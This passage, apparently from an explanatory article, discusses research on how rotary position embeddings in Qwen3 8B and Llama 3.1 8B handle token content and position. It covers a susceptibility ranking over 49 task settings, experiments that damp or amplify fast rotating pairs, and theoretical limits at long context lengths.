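One of their measurements supports the semantic role of slow pairs fairly directly. They compared scores for different keys in the first layer of Qwen3 8B, and pair 51, which turns by only 0.54 radians over 32,768 tokens, accounted for 92% of the sum of the squared differences. Earlier measurements of vector length couldn't show whether a long slow pair distinguishes one token from another. Pair 51 does, at least in this layer, although a few very large differences could dominate a sum of squares.

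### Forty-nine task settings

Wu, Du and Peng ran Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 49 settings from nine benchmark sources to see which failure threatens which task, with 2,211 examples per model. Each setting is a task at one length or level of difficulty. They saved the queries and keys from each run, held them fixed and recalculated the scores at every distance up to the length of the input. They did this for the 5% of heads in which the share of fast pairs varied most between settings.

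Each setting then gets one rank for how stable its preferences are and another for how strongly its scores respond to a one-token shift. The susceptibility to reversal is

$$w_S = \frac12 + \frac{r_S - r_P}{2 \times 48},$$

where $r_S$ is the semantic rank, $r_P$ the positional rank, and 1 the best. A setting ranked 40th for stability and 16th for positional response gets 0.75. The measure is relative, so a high value doesn't mean that reversals actually caused wrong answers.

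Reasoning tasks mostly fall in the half more prone to reversal, while multi-key retrieval, where the model must find the entry for one key among many, falls in the half more prone to insensitivity. The two models' rankings correlate at 0.66.

Text length explains part of this pattern. When the nominal length of the task of tracking a person's location increases from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the task's susceptibility rises from 0.35 to 0.61 in Qwen and from 0.54 to 0.77 in Llama. Many of the reasoning settings are 16,000 tokens long, and the multi-key ones are all 8,000. But even at 8,000 tokens, the nine reasoning tasks from the benchmark BABILong average 0.52 in Qwen and 0.62 in Llama, while the four multi-key settings average 0.30 and 0.24.

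### Damping and amplifying the fast pairs

Wu, Du and Peng next changed the fast pairs in the same heads. In settings more prone to reversal, they froze, zeroed or halved the pairs. In the other settings, they multiplied the pairs' contribution by 1.5, 2 or 2.5. Where none of these changes helped, they tried again with 10% of heads and other strengths.

They count a pair as fast if it turns by at least about five radians over the prompt. For Qwen3 and a prompt of 16,384 tokens, 38 of the 64 pairs meet this threshold, including one that takes about 18,000 tokens to complete a turn. The experiment therefore perturbs pairs with middle frequencies as well as those that pick out neighbouring tokens.

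Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 settings for Qwen and 32 for Llama. Qwen's largest gain was in counting the objects a person holds, where zeroing the fast pairs raised accuracy from 4% to 24% on 25 examples. Such questions probably have only a few plausible answers, so 24% may be no better than guessing. Llama's largest gain was in naming the item next to a given one in a list, where amplification raised accuracy from 0% to 25%, or three of 12 examples.

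Wu, Du and Peng acknowledge that they chose these as the best of several candidates, using the same examples on which they measured the gain. Choosing this way produces apparent gains even from noise. If a change were as likely to lower a score as to raise it, the best of three independent changes would beat the original seven times out of eight. For the first round, the table avoids this problem by averaging each change's effect, in percentage points, over all the settings where they tried it.

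| Change to the fast pairs | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | −0.5 | +2.4 |
| Zeroed | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Halved | −1.2 | +1.7 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Multiplied by 2 | −0.8 | −20.4 |
| Multiplied by 2.5 | −1.0 | −37.3 |

On average, damping the fast pairs has almost no effect, while amplifying them doesn't help Qwen and badly hurts Llama. Doubling them in 5% of Llama's heads lowers accuracy on one multi-key task from 83% to 5%. This drop is consistent with amplified fast pairs outweighing a content match, but it could equally be caused by attention scores far larger than any in training.

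Zeroing the pairs changed scores very little on average, which is more informative than the headline gains. On tasks that mostly need reasoning, a model can lose over half of the pairs in these heads without getting noticeably worse. If the fast pairs held useful content that rotation was scrambling, freezing them should beat zeroing them, because freezing restores the content. In Llama, freezing did better in 14 settings and zeroing in 7. In Qwen, freezing did better in 4 and zeroing in 8. The rest were ties, and most of the differences were one or two answers.

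The list task is the clearest exception. In Qwen, every first-round attempt to weaken or freeze the fast pairs lowered accuracy at all three text lengths. Zeroing them, for example, cut accuracy at the shortest length from 50% to 25%. The diagnosis had placed this task among the three most prone to reversal, so it led to the wrong treatment here. The result fits the positional role of fast pairs, since naming a neighbour requires single-token precision, but with 12 examples per length it is suggestive at most. Wu, Du and Peng also tried each setting only in its assigned direction, so they can't show that the diagnosis generally chooses better than chance.

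### Why would retrieval need position?

Multi-key retrieval is more vulnerable to positional insensitivity than to reversal, probably because only part of the task is semantic. Slow pairs handle the long-distance match to the key. Fast pairs handle the local steps, which are connecting the key to the value beside it and checking that the tokens of a multi-token key match in the right order.

The settings suggest the same division. In NoLiMa, another retrieval benchmark, the model must find a fact that is associated with the question but doesn't share its wording, so it has to match by meaning. Seven of the benchmark's eight combinations of setting and model fall in the half prone to reversal. Retrieval by exact key and retrieval by meaning therefore mostly fall in opposite halves, which makes "retrieval" too broad a category for testing the hypothesis. Low susceptibility to reversal could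 also mean only that exact matches are very stable, not that positional precision is lacking.

### Does RoPE fail at both jobs in the end?

In May, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) had drawn a more pessimistic conclusion in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*. Two of them, Du and Peng, are also authors of the September paper. The May paper proves that, as the context grows, a key that outscores another at one position becomes as likely as not to lose to it at a different position. The preference for nearer positions also disappears, so a much more distant copy of a token outscores a nearer one about half the time. A score can stay exactly the same when a token moves or when another token replaces it.

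This happens because every rotating pair's term averages out to zero over a long enough text. Barbero and colleagues' theorem about a single pair holds for the same reason.

The context length at which the theorem's limit becomes relevant depends on the model. According to Wu, Du and Peng, the earlier analysis assumes that no single frequency dominates the score. Pair 51 in Qwen3's first layer clearly dominates, and it takes about 95,000 tokens to rotate a quarter turn. A content match in that pair could therefore persist for tens of thousands of tokens before the limit became relevant.

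Raising the base delays the loss of content matching, but Du and colleagues prove that it also makes positions harder to distinguish. The pair counts in the table, which assume 64 pairs and a text of 32,768 tokens, show why.

| Base | Pairs that turn at least 0.1 radians per token | Pairs that turn less than one radian over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 | 0 |
| 500,000 | 12 | 13 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 22 |

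A larger base leaves fewer pairs for local and mid-range positions and more for long-distance matching. The fastest pairs stay fast, so a previous-token head should lose little. Locating an exact position far away is harder because it needs pairs at many intermediate speeds.

A note accompanying *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably* reports that models optimised for needle tests struggle to name the k-th item in a list, and takes this as confirmation that using several heads and layers doesn't overcome the limits of one head. The failure fits the theory, as does the trouble current models had with counting in Urrutia and colleagues' tests. In both cases, though, the cause may be unrelated to rotation, and only a comparison of models with different rotation speeds would settle it.

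The theorem's argument about tokens also depends on every pair rotating. Gemma 4's global layers leave three quarters of their pairs unrotated. These layers can keep a content preference over any length of text if the unrotated pairs give the right key a score advantage larger than the variation from the fast pairs. The unrotated pairs don't help the layers tell distant positions apart.
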